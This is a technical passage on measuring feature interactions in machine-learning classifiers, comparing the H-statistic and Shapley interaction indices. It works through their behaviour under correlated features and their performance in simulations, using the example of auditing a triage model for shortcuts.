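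The indices are simpler to compute for tree ensembles, because the output of an ensemble is a sum over the leaves of its trees. By linearity, an algorithm can compute the indices for each leaf separately and add the results. Whether a record reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so by the dummy axiom the algorithm can ignore all other features for that leaf. A leaf reached after six tests therefore involves at most 64 sets of features, however many features the data have.

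The Python library *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes TreeSHAP-IQ, an exact algorithm for trees. In Oh's tests with eight features, it took about 0.01 seconds per case for boosted trees and 0.26 for random forests. With 200 features, it averaged 17 seconds across the two kinds of model. TreeSHAP-IQ needs access to the trees, as do the fast algorithms for partial dependence.

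For a model that can only be queried, the auditor has to estimate the index from a sample of feature sets. One method draws random orderings of the features. For the Shapley interaction index, each ordering gives information only about adjacent pairs. With thirty features, that is 29 of the 435 pairs, and computing their joint effects takes 60 payoffs.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (*SHAP-IQ*, 2023) make better use of each query by rewriting the index as a sum over all sets of features. Each set's payoff, minus v(∅), contributes to the estimate for every pair. It is added if the set contains both features of the pair or neither, and subtracted if it contains exactly one, with a weight that depends on the set's size. Every new payoff therefore updates all 435 estimates. Their algorithm, also called SHAP-IQ, evaluates all of the smallest and largest sets where the budget allows and samples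 the others.

SHAP-IQ's estimates are provably correct on average and converge to the true index. With K sampled sets, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single draw. Halving the error for the same guarantee therefore takes four times as many sets. SHAP-IQ can also estimate a few chosen pairs without estimating the rest. The usual method for Faith-Shap has to solve for all the scores together, which means 465 unknowns for thirty attributes.

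One example in the shapiq documentation uses a budget of 1,024 payoffs to explain one prediction. If each payoff is an average over 100 reference records, one patient requires about 100,000 predictions, and 2,000 patients require about 200 million. Pairwise H for thirty yes/no attributes required 3.5 million predictions for the whole sample. At the speed of the language models in Delaunay's audit, one patient would take more than three hours. Setting unknown features to one fixed baseline reduces the number of predictions a hundredfold but changes what the index measures.

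Averaging over a small reference sample also adds error. Oh repeated the calculation ten times, using a different sample of 100 reference records and evaluating every subset of features each time. The scores of the truly interacting pairs still had a standard deviation of 31% of their mean. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with new reference records before giving much weight to a pair's exact rank.

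### Words and image regions as players

Players can be words or image regions as well as table columns. For text, an analyst can remove a word by substituting a neutral token. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect a working sentiment model to show an interaction between "not" and the "good" or "bad" that follows it, and say that a network without one needs fixing. For images, *How does this interaction affect me?* divides the picture into regions of similar pixels and blacks out the absent ones.

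The choice of players limits which combinations an analysis can find. If the players are image regions, the calibration patch in a skin lesion image can be one player and the lesion another. But no region of a stars-and-moons image corresponds to vertical position. To find an interaction between the object's two coordinates, an auditor would have to make the coordinates the players and redraw each image with the object moved, which requires already suspecting that position matters.

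### From single predictions to a global score

Herbinger and colleagues note that SHAP interaction values were originally available only for individual predictions, and derive a global index from them. The shapiq library similarly combines the scores of many predictions in a bar chart. Averaging the signed scores would not work. In the triage example, +1 and −1 occur equally often, so the average is 0. If all the features are independent, the average is 0 for every pair in every model, because each of the four terms in the joint effect averages to the model's mean output.

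Averaging absolute values avoids this. It gives 1 for the triage classifier and 1/2 for A and B in the day-and-night version, where the pairwise interaction energy is zero. But estimation errors no longer cancel either, so a pair with no interaction will usually score above zero.

This average also obscures rare combinations. If each attribute occurs independently in a tenth of the records, the 1% of patients with both have an index of 3.24, but the average absolute value over all patients is only 0.13. An auditor searching for shortcuts can recover the larger figure by averaging over only the records with both attributes, provided the sample contains enough of them. This is a practical advantage of starting from individual predictions.

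A global score can also come from a game in which the value of a set of features is the model's loss when only those features are known. Muschalik and colleagues include such a game. Its interactions describe how two features jointly affect accuracy, so measuring them requires labelled cases. If the data contain the shortcut, the portable-scan pair would look useful.

### What a negative sign can mean

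Muschalik and colleagues read a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. This reading fits two of the simplest cases. For 4AB, a patient with both attributes gets an interaction of +1. For a classifier that gives log-odds of 4 when either attribute is present, the same patient gets −1, because either attribute alone would have been enough.

A negative value can also occur without substitution. Under 4AB, a portable scan from another hospital also gets −1, because the portable machine has no effect when the other condition is missing. Oh makes the same comparison on the probability scale. An OR with both inputs active and an AND with one input inactive both have an interaction of −0.25, although the inputs substitute for each other in the OR, while the inactive input switches off the other's effect in the AND.

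A positive sign can also mislead. A scan with neither attribute gets +1 under 4AB, although its prediction is below average. Either absence alone lowers the expected output from 1 to 0, so the second has no further effect. *How does this interaction affect me?* gives a similar example of a negative film review containing the words "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the sentiment score, but their interaction is positive because together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The sign shows whether the joint effect is above or below that sum, and the pair may move the prediction in the opposite direction.

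Oh resolves the ambiguity by also looking at what the other features do without the one in question. The index is −1 in two of the triage cases, the either-attribute classifier with both attributes present and the 4AB classifier with only A present. In both, knowing A alone raises the expected output by 1, and adding A to B changes nothing. But knowing B alone raises the expected output by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second. Oh labels A redundant if the other features reproduce at least half of the effect that A has lost. Otherwise A is "gated", or switched off.

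In tests on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, rules based only on a feature's own score and its interaction score never distinguished the redundant cases from the gated ones. Oh's method identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. Its rules worked about equally well on Shapley scores, so Shapley methods can provide the information needed to distinguish the cases, although the interaction score alone does not. For a pair of yes/no attributes, an auditor can get this information by printing v(∅), v({A}), v({B}) and v({A,B}) next to the index.

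## What correlated attributes do to both measures

Most of the worked figures so far assume that attributes A (a portable machine) and B (the particular hospital) are independent. In practice, attributes are often correlated. If that hospital owns most of the region's portable machines, a portable scan will usually come from there.

The classifier is still f = 4AB, and each attribute is still present in half the records. The only change is in q, the share of records with both attributes, which equals the share with neither. Raising q from 0.25 to 0.45 raises the correlation, ρ = 4q − 1, from 0 to 0.8. At q = 0.45, 90% of portable scans come from the particular hospital, and portable scans from elsewhere make up 5% of all records. The calculations use exact proportions, so the results have no sampling error.

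### H falls while the Shapley index rises

The partial dependence functions don't change with q. PD_A is still 2a, PD_B is still 2b, and the joint function is still 4ab. But the average of the joint function over the records is now 4q, so after centring the residual is

4ab − 2a − 2b + 2 − 4q.

This equals 2 − 4q when a record has both attributes or neither, and −4q when it has only one. Weighting the squares by the shares of records gives the interaction energy:

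2q(2 − 4q)² + (1 − 2q)(4q)² = 8q(1 − 2q).

The variance of the joint function is 16q(1 − q). Dividing the energy by the variance gives

H² = (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q)).

H² therefore falls from 0.333 at q = 0.25 to 0.091 at q = 0.45, and reaches 0 when A and B always coincide.

The Shapley interaction index with the marginal value function moves the other way. Here v(∅) = 4q, v({A}) = 2a, v({B}) = 2b and v({A,B}) = 4ab, so the index is 4q for a patient with both attributes or neither and 4q − 2 for a patient with only one. Its mean absolute value is

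8q² + 2(1 − 2q)²,

which rises from 1 to 1.64.

As the correlation ρ strengthens, the energy, 1 − ρ², falls and the mean absolute index, 1 + ρ², rises. This happens because the index equals the H-statistic's residual plus 2ρ for every patient. Centring removes this constant from the residual but not from the index. At ρ = 0.8, the index is 1.8 for nine patients in ten and −0.2 for the rest. It is large on average but varies little, and the energy measures only the variation.

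Herbinger and colleagues derive this constant for a more general model, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂, in which both features have an average of zero. The SHAP interaction value, half the index, is

½(β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₂E[X₁X₂]).

The last term contains the covariance of the two features. It is the same for every case and vanishes if the features are independent. They also derive the numerator of H²:

β₁₂²[Var(X₁)Var(X₂) − Cov(X₁, X₂)² + Cov(X₁², X₂²)].

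In the triage example, the last covariance is zero because each attribute is always half a unit from its average, which leaves 1 − ρ². For two normally distributed features with variance 1, the last covariance is 2ρ², so the energy is β₁₂²(1 + ρ²) and rises as the correlation gets stronger.

Correlation can also raise H². Suppose the classifier responds to portable scans from everywhere except the particular hospital, so that f = 4A(1 − B). At ρ = 0.8 the energy is again 0.36, but H² rises from 0.333 to 0.474. The separate effects of A and B now have opposite signs, so they partly cancel when the attributes occur together, which shrinks the denominator. An auditor therefore can't correct for correlation by assuming it always biases H² in the same direction.

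One remedy is to average over a grid with product weights, as Gao and Sun do, instead of over the actual records. Each combination of A and B then has weight 1/4 for any q, so for f = 4AB the energy stays at 1 and H² at 1/3. Herbinger and colleagues' own measure, REPID, also evaluates the feature of interest at fixed grid values. They prove that correlation between that feature and the others does not affect REPID, though correlations among the other features still might.

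Without such a grid, the score depends on the auditor's reference sample as well as on the model. Suppose two auditors query the same classifier and make no errors, but one draws records from a region where the attributes are independent and the other from a region where their correlation is 0.8. The second auditor gets an H² less than a third of the first's, but a mean absolute Shapley index 64% higher.

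### What changes with the conditional value function

The conditional value function, which fills in unknown attributes from matching records, agrees with the marginal version only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note. For a patient with both attributes, v({A}) and v({B}) are now both 8q. The index is therefore

4 − 8q − 8q + 4q = 4 − 12q.

It falls from 1 at q = 0.25 to −1.4 at q = 0.45, crossing zero at a correlation of 1/3. At that correlation, an auditor who examined only patients with both attributes would find no interaction, even though the classifier uses only the combination of the two attributes.

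The additive classifier f = 2A + 2B also gives these patients log-odds of 4. Its average output is 2, and knowing either attribute raises the expected output to 2 + 4q. Its conditional index is

4 − 2(2 + 4q) + 2 = 2 − 8q,

which falls from 0 to −1.6. With the marginal value function, the index for this classifier is zero at every correlation, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Correlation can change the size of an interaction in the marginal index, but it can't create one in an additive model. In the conditional index it can.

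| Correlation | H² of 4AB | Mean absolute marginal index of 4AB | Conditional index of 4AB, both present | Conditional index of 2A + 2B, both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.250 | 1.11 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.091 | 1.64 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the last two columns are almost the same. The conditional indices for patients with neither attribute are also close, at 1.8 for 4AB and 1.6 for 2A + 2B. The indices differ clearly only for patients with exactly one attribute, at −1.8 for 4AB and 0 for 2A + 2B. These patients make up a tenth of the records, so their indices have little effect on an average.

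Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, work through nearly the same function. They use f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated normal features. If A and B are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, 4AB is this function plus a constant. With the conditional value function, their Shapley values imply a pair index of

x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂² − 1).

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this is 1 − 3ρ, which is 4 − 12q in different notation. They argue that such explanations are not faithful to the original formula. They describe alternative value functions based on oblique projections, which account for the dependence between features. With these, the terms in ρ disappear for this function, and each feature gets its own term plus half of the product. They also consider the choice of value function more important than the choice of rule for dividing the credit. Switching from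 one Shapley interaction index to another would not help here, because with only two features all the indices give the pair the same score.

### When the data cannot separate two models

If A and B always coincide, every record has both attributes or neither. Four different models then give identical outputs on those records: 4AB, 2A + 2B, 4A (which doesn't use the hospital) and 4B (which doesn't use the machine) all give 4 when both attributes are present and 0 when neither is. The conditional value function uses only model outputs for combinations that occur, so it gives all four models the same scores. For a patient with both attributes, the index is −½[f(1,1) − f(0,0)], or −2.

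The H-statistic computed at the actual records doesn't separate the models either, although its partial dependence functions use predictions on the missing combinations. The residual for 4AB is the same in both kinds of record, so centring removes it. The marginal Shapley index does separate them, since it is 2 for 4AB and 0 for the other three, but only because it uses predictions on portable scans from other hospitals, which the sample doesn't contain.

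Training has the same difficulty because all four models fit the training data equally well, so the learning algorithm, not the evidence, determines which one a developer gets. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* describes a version of this problem with numerical features. If the true relationship is a curve in one variable, a model can fit it with that variable alone or with an interaction between it and a close correlate. For example, x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal when x₂ is nearly equal to x₁. If the model uses the interaction, a measure would be right to report it, but the interaction would reveal nothing about the true relationship.

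Friedman and Popescu's remedy applies to models built from trees. When choosing a variable to split on, the algorithm favours those already used higher up the same branch. This makes two correlated variables less likely to appear in the same rule. They recommend making this preference as strong as possible without losing accuracy on held-out data. The developer has to do this during training, so an auditor who can only query the model cannot use it.

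A perfectly correlated copy of an attribute can also dilute a real interaction. Suppose A and B are independent, but the record contains B twice, perhaps as a hospital code and again as a billing code. A classifier might then compute 2AB + 2AB′, where B′ is the copy. Its predictions on real records stay the same, but the interaction energy of A and B drops from 1 to 0.25, and H² drops from 1/3 to 1/6. A and B′ get the same scores. If k copies share the effect equally, A's pair with each copy has an energy of 1/k². An auditor could reduce this risk by finding near-duplicate attributes and treating each group of them as one player before ranking pairs.

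### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal value function using a model that depends on only one of two yes/no features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The features are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The conditional value function gives x₂ a Shapley value of 1/4 or −1/4, the same as x₁, while the marginal value function gives x₂ zero.

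The same happens with interactions. If the triage classifier is f = 4A, the conditional index for a patient with both attributes is 2 − 8q, or −1.6 at a correlation of 0.8. This would seriously mislead an auditor who wants to know which pairs the classifier uses, because it indicates a strong interaction between the portable machine and the hospital even though the classifier never uses the hospital.

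Janzing and colleagues base their choice on a causal argument. They distinguish a patient's real properties from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, so the argument requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the outside world. To find the effect of entering A = 1, an analyst should set that input and leave the others with their usual joint distribution, as the marginal value function does. Merely observing that A = 1 would also change the probable value of B. Enouen and Liu (2025) object in *INSTASHAP* that the argument covers only what causes the model to change its prediction, not what causes the outcome.

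Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. (The data manifold is the region of input space where realistic cases lie.) In their strongest example, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. A developer could therefore use marginal values to claim that a model had stopped using sex when its decisions had hardly changed.

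Marginal methods can miss a spurious combination in the same way. Suppose the scan record also includes a field C that identifies the machine, with C = 1 only for the particular hospital's portable machine. The classifier f = 4C then relies on the same shortcut as 4AB and gives every patient the same log-odds as 4AB does. But f does not use A or B as inputs, so their interaction energy and marginal index are both zero. The conditional value function does detect an interaction, because A and B together reveal C. When A and B are independent of each other, their joint effect for a patient with both is 1 if C is unknown and 0 if C is known, so the index is 1/2. An auditor using marginal methods would have to find the shortcut through C.

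These arguments concern different questions, and so do the experiments on both sides. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test nearly guarantees this result, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the output by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value.

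The conditional ranking did better in their second experiment, which used gene activity data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and checked how many of the 40 each ranking recovered. Sparse models tend to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because conditional values spread the credit back over the group. This helps when the goal is to learn about biology, but it makes it harder to learn what a particular model does, because some of the credit goes to genes the model dropped.

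Frye and colleagues show that conditional values closely follow the data. If a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, v(S) becomes the true probability of the label given the features in S. They tested this on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten yes/no features. Shapley values based on the accuracy of those forests agreed with the conditional values for a single forest trained on all ten. For an accurate triage classifier, a conditional interaction therefore describes how A and B jointly predict urgency in the reference population, which an analyst with labelled records could work out without the classifier.

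The marginal version is also better for detecting shortcuts because it shows the difference between 4AB and 2A + 2B more clearly. This difference matters when conditions change, which is when shortcuts cause harm. If other hospitals buy more portable machines, the first classifier will give their portable scans log-odds of 0 (a probability of 0.50), while the second will give them log-odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88). Conditional scores from the old data show little of this difference because portable scans from other hospitals were rare.

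### Queries about records that hardly occur

The drawback of the marginal version is that it relies heavily on model outputs for unusual combinations. Suppose the reference sample has 2,000 records and the correlation is 0.8. Only 100 records are portable scans from other hospitals. To compute v({A}) for a portable scan, the auditor sets A to 1 in all 2,000 records, and 1,000 of the resulting queries describe portable scans from other hospitals.

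The effect on the score can be calculated. For any classifier of A and B, the marginal index for a patient with both attributes is

q[f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)].

At q = 0.45, changing f(1,0) by one unit therefore changes the index by 0.45, even though only 5% of records have that combination. The same change moves the conditional index by only 0.05.

This matters because training gives a developer little control over what a model does where data are scarce. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If an analyst removes pixels by blacking them out, the explanation for a real dog may partly reflect how the classifier handles black pixels. A developer can also exploit regions with little data to mislead an auditor. If A and B always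 coincide, the developer can change f(1,0) and f(0,1) from 0 to 2 without altering any prediction on real data, and the marginal interaction disappears.

Frye and colleagues measured how often such queries lead to wrong explanations, in a synthetic test with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden yes/no variable. In the remaining 1%, five of them were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation would give those five features the largest Shapley values. The marginal version failed to do this in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version was wrong far less often. The test is hard for marginal methods because they fill in features at random, which breaks the correlations that the detector is meant to check. But a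 classifier that has learned which combinations are normal could cause similar errors.

The conditional version is harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard, but notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated. Frye and colleagues could look up matching records because they had only ten yes/no features. If fourteen of thirty attributes are known, there are 16,384 possible patterns, so most would have no match among 2,000 records. The auditor would need a second model to approximate the conditional distribution, and errors in that model would appear as interactions in the classifier.

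Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticise marginal values for their sensitivity to what a model does outside the data, and conditional values for depending too much on the data distribution. Their method keeps the marginal approach but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs, which makes the manipulation above harder. But if every record with exactly one of the two attributes counts as unrealistic, 4AB and 2A + 2B agree on every remaining input, so no method restricted to those inputs can tell them apart.

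An auditor can at least separate rare combinations from impossible ones. A portable scan from another hospital is ordinary but uncommon in the sample, and it makes sense to ask how the classifier would handle it. A score that depends on impossible records, such as a pregnant man aged 90, is not very informative about future patients. Reporting the number of records for each combination of A and B in a table beside the interaction score would show how much the score depends on unusual inputs. The auditor could also run the classifier on the 100 real portable scans from elsewhere and check whether the predictions resemble those for the artificial ones.

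### Synergy and redundancy

The negative conditional scores can be interpreted as redundancy in the data. If A and B usually occur together, learning B after A adds little information. In the either-attribute classifier discussed earlier, the redundancy comes instead from the output rule, which makes one attribute enough even when the two are independent.

Enouen and Liu propose a way to classify interactions when features are correlated. They take the joint part of the prediction, which for two features is the conditional index, and compute its covariance with the model's output over all records. A positive covariance means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. For 4AB the covariance is

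(1 + ρ)(1 − 3ρ).

For 4AB, the Shapley interaction index is 1 when the attributes are independent, 0 when their correlation ρ is 1/3, and −2.52 when ρ is 0.8. For 2A + 2B, it is −2ρ(1 + ρ), or −2.88 when ρ is 0.8. At that correlation, the attributes would count as redundant in both classifiers, although 4AB has no effect unless both attributes are present.

The label is wrong for 4AB because the conditional index adds two things together. For a patient with both attributes,

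1 − 3ρ = (1 − ρ) − 2ρ.

The term −2ρ is the conditional index of 2A + 2B, which reflects only the overlap between the attributes. The remaining term, 1 − ρ, is exactly the residual from the H-statistic. At a correlation of 0.8, these terms are −1.6 and 0.2. Enouen and Liu conclude that the Shapley value and Faith-Shap can't distinguish synergy from redundancy, because both measures are built from joint parts that already mix them.

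In this example, the H-statistic's residual is the error in approximating 4AB by 2A + 2B − (2 − 4q), the additive function of A and B closest to it over the actual records. The interaction energy is the mean square of that error, 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.8, an additive model can therefore approximate 4AB with a typical error of only 0.6 in log-odds. The fall in energy correctly reflects how little the interaction matters for these records, but the lower figure would understate the interaction in a population where the correlation is weaker.

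Mathematicians have extended this split to more features. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* proves that dependent features have a unique decomposition into single and joint parts under two assumptions, one of which rules out perfect functional dependence. When A and B always coincide, that assumption fails and the split is no longer unique, as with the four equivalent models above. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) constructs such a decomposition for yes/no features with any joint distribution. It also states that, for dependent inputs in general, no closed formula exists and the calculation is intractable.

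*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) instead proposes DIP, a method that splits the predictive power of two groups of features into what each achieves alone, what they gain through interaction, and what results from their dependence. It could show a developer that A and B overlap heavily and also interact. Like the loss-based game described earlier, it requires labelled data and would count a shortcut in those data as useful.

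As a simpler check, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model to match the original one. If it reproduces the original's predictions, an explanation based on separate effects is adequate. An auditor can do this with queries and a reference sample. In a dataset on forest cover, they identify altitude and soil type as a redundant pair, because some soils occur only at low altitudes and others only at high ones. An additive model predicted the tree species with 72.4% accuracy, and a model that allowed some interactions reached 82.2%. Purely redundant features, like those in 2A + 2B, need no interaction terms, so the gain suggests that something besides redundancy was present in those data.

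Correlated attributes can still distort methods that stay closer to real records. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) examine how small changes in one feature affect the prediction for cases that already have similar values of it. They report that strong correlations can shift their estimated curves by different amounts in different places, so their test may fail to recognize an interaction that is a simple product.

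### Shortcuts that leave no interaction

Even a perfect measure applied to independent attributes would miss some shortcuts. The classifier 2A + 2B relies on two attributes that have no real bearing on urgency, and it gives a portable scan from the particular hospital a probability of 0.98, the same as 4AB does. But its effects add up in log-odds, so its interaction energy, its H² and its marginal Shapley index are all zero. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a spurious pair. Searching one attribute at a time would do better here, because the partial dependence on each attribute rises by 2. On the probability scale the classifier does have an interaction of −0.280, but this doesn't show that the pair is spurious, because it would be the same if the attributes were medically relevant.

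The other extreme is an exclusive-or rule, which gives log-odds of 4 when exactly one attribute is present and 0 otherwise. Since each attribute is present in half the records, both single-attribute curves are flat and H² is 1, as for the rule that separates stars from moons. H² stays at 1 for any correlation short of perfect.

| Classifier | H², independent | H², correlation 0.8 | Energy, independent | Energy, correlation 0.8 |
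|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A + 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4AB | 0.333 | 0.091 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 4A(1 − B) | 0.333 | 0.474 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.44 |

All four classifiers could be equally spurious, yet their H² values range from 0 to 1 because their rules take different forms. Even the exclusive-or's H² of 1 depends on how common the attributes are. If each attribute occurs independently in a tenth of the records, the two seldom occur together, so the rule is nearly the same as "either attribute is present". The single-attribute curves are then no longer flat, and H² falls to 0.22.

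## Simulations in which the true interactions are known

In a simulation, researchers write the formula that produces the data, so they know every pair of attributes that interacts in it. Nobody knows this for a real triage classifier. If the model being scored has the same form as the formula, a wrong score is an error in the measure. But a random forest or neural network may have learned interactions that the formula doesn't contain, so a score that disagrees with the formula may still describe the model correctly.

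### When the model matches the formula

An experiment from 2022 tested the effect of correlation on a model of the first kind. Herbinger and colleagues drew 1,000 cases with four features between −1 and 1 and generated the outcome from

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

plus a little noise. They fitted a linear model with exactly these terms and measured how strongly x₂ interacts with each of the other features. The formula treats x₁ and x₃ alike, so they should get equal scores, and x₄ should get zero. With independent features, the H-statistic, the SHAP interaction index and two alternatives all gave this result on average over 30 repetitions.

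The researchers then raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ to about 0.9. H for that pair fell below H for x₂ and x₃, while the SHAP index rose above it, as in the calculations for 4AB. The two alternatives, REPID and an index by Greenwell and colleagues, did not change. The Greenwell index measures how much the partial dependence on one feature varies across fixed values of the other.

When Herbinger and colleagues cut the separate effect of x₁ from 1 to 0.1, Greenwell's index fell and H rose, although the interaction was unchanged. In another version with small separate effects, H was close to 1 for two pairs even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other. Only REPID, their own method, was unaffected by both kinds of change.

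They also tried a harder formula with ten independent features, in which x₂ interacts with five others. One of their models was a smooth regression with the correct interaction terms, but in most repetitions H missed its interaction between x₁ and x₂. This is probably because the two features interact only through a term that adds 2x₃ when both are positive. Since x₃ averages zero, the term disappears from the joint partial dependence on x₁ and x₂, just as the day-and-night effect did for A and B. This explanation is simpler than the one Herbinger and colleagues suggest, which is that the large separate effect of x₁ may have hidden the interaction. Ranking by interaction energy would miss the interaction too.

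### Ranking pairs in a model that has learned from data

Inglis and colleagues had tested a learned model in 2021. They simulated 1,000 cases with ten independent features between 0 and 1, using a standard benchmark formula:

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise.

In the simulated data, only x₁ and x₂ interact, and the last five features have no effect. In a random forest trained on these data, H was high for the true pair but also for many pairs of useless features. Dropping H's denominator removed most of these false interactions.

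That simulation used one formula and one type of model, and its results were shown as heatmaps. In November 2026, Gao and Sun measured how large the problem is on twelve formulas, including the same benchmark, with 10,000 cases and 32 repetitions each. They scored each ranking by Recall@15, the share of the true pairs that appear in its top 15. They also reported average precision, which covers the whole ranking and is higher when true pairs rank near the top.

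| Measure | Recall@15 | Average precision | How it was run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | 0.88 | 0.90 | Same fitted boosted trees |
| TreeSHAP | 0.87 | 0.88 | Same fitted boosted trees |
| H² | 0.48 | 0.38 | Same fitted boosted trees |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | 0.87 | 0.87 | Reference implementation |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.72 | 0.71 | Reference implementation |
| Faith-Shap | 0.56 | 0.49 | Reference implementation |

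TreeSHAP computes SHAP interaction values from the structure of the trees, but it did no better than interaction energy, which needs only predictions. The first three measures used the same trained models, and energy and H² also used the same grids, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.48 comes entirely from the denominator of H².

The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Faith-Shap's result of 0.56 depends on the implementation and the number of feature sets sampled as well as on the index itself, so it does not show that the index is poor. Sampling error may explain part of the difference between TreeSHAP-IQ, which is exact, and SHAP-IQ, which works from a sample.

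Gao and Sun also found that, in 96 of the runs, 88% of the false pairs in H²'s top 15 joined two irrelevant features. They then compared every true pair with every false pair from the same run. Energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of comparisons, and H² reversed the order in 7.5% of those. Even this error rate can push a true pair well out of the top 15. A model with thirty features has 435 pairs, and if ten are true, a true pair that ranks below 7.5% of the false ones drops about 32 places.

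In one such run, the ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them ranked in the top 15 by H². The other ten pairs in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features with energies at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

Even in a simulation, it isn't always obvious which pairs should count as true. For ten of the formulas, the benchmark labels two features a true pair if they share a term, so a term with several features produces many pairs. Gao and Sun calculated the actual interaction strength of the 104 pairs labelled true and found that 40 were below 2% of the standard deviation of the formula's output. Two of these had no interaction, because their terms are additive over the range of the data.

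### Deciding where the list should end

A ranking has a top 15 even if the model contains no interactions. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 61 false positives if none interacted. Gao and Sun therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false pairs in the list even when the tests depend on one another. It keeps three of the 1,225 pairs only if their p-values are below about 0.000016.

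Friedman and Popescu's test can't reach such small p-values with a practical number of retrained models. With 100 models, the corrected test kept no pair in any of 440 runs. Gao and Sun then assumed that H² follows a normal distribution when there is no interaction, which allows smaller p-values. Their version returned about 74 pairs from data with three true ones. It also returned more false pairs as the number of features grew, averaging 0.6 on purely additive data with ten features, 8 with thirty and 25 with fifty.

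Their alternative, LENS, is the two-model method mentioned earlier. It works as follows.

1. Split the data into three parts. Train one model on the first part and another, with the same algorithm, on the second.
2. For each pair, compute the first model's joint partial dependence on a grid and remove the row and column effects. Call the remaining table r₁. Its strength is the square root of its interaction energy.
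3. Compute the same table r₂ for the second model, using records from the third part of the data.
4. Calculate how much of the first pattern the second model reproduces, weighting each cell by its grid weight w: θ = Σ w r₁r₂ / Σ w r₁².
5. Multiply θ by the strength of r₁. Keep the pair if the result is significantly above a minimum.

θ is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The minimum in the last step is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions.

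The 2% floor matters because two models can share the same mistake. Suppose the true function is ax₁ + bx₂, where each feature is −1 or 1, and a small decision tree splits on x₂ only when x₁ is 1. The tree's output is then

ax₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂.

The last term is an interaction that the true function lacks, and a tree of this shape will have it even after retraining. When Gao and Sun removed the floor, neural networks trained on additive data with fifty features kept an average of 403 false pairs, almost all of them far too weak to matter.

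### Confidence intervals from retrained models

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, attach a confidence interval to each pair. They measure how much the prediction error rises when they retrain the model without feature j (Δ_j), without feature k (Δ_k), and without both (Δ_jk). The score is

Δ_j + Δ_k − Δ_jk.

If two features help only together, removing either one loses the whole benefit. The sum counts that loss twice and Δ_jk counts it once, so the score is positive. If one feature duplicates the other, removing either one does no harm but removing both does, so the score is negative. Little and colleagues suggest using negative scores to find important features that are correlated with each other.

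In simulated classification data with 500 cases and ten features, Little and colleagues' measure ranked the intended pair first more often than H or Faith-Shap did. In a third scenario, the formula contained a product of three features instead. Little and colleagues counted the pair x₁ and x₂ as having no interaction there, but Faith-Shap ranked it first in about a quarter of runs, which they take as a sign of poor calibration. An index limited to pairs has to divide a three-way effect among the three pairs involved, which could also explain the result. If one of those three pairs always ranked first, and each did so equally often, each would rank first in a third of runs.

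One version of the method splits the data once into training and test cases, while another trains thousands of small models on random subsets of cases and features. In tests with a pair of features that did not interact, the 90% intervals contained the target quantity at least 90% of the time once the sample was large enough.

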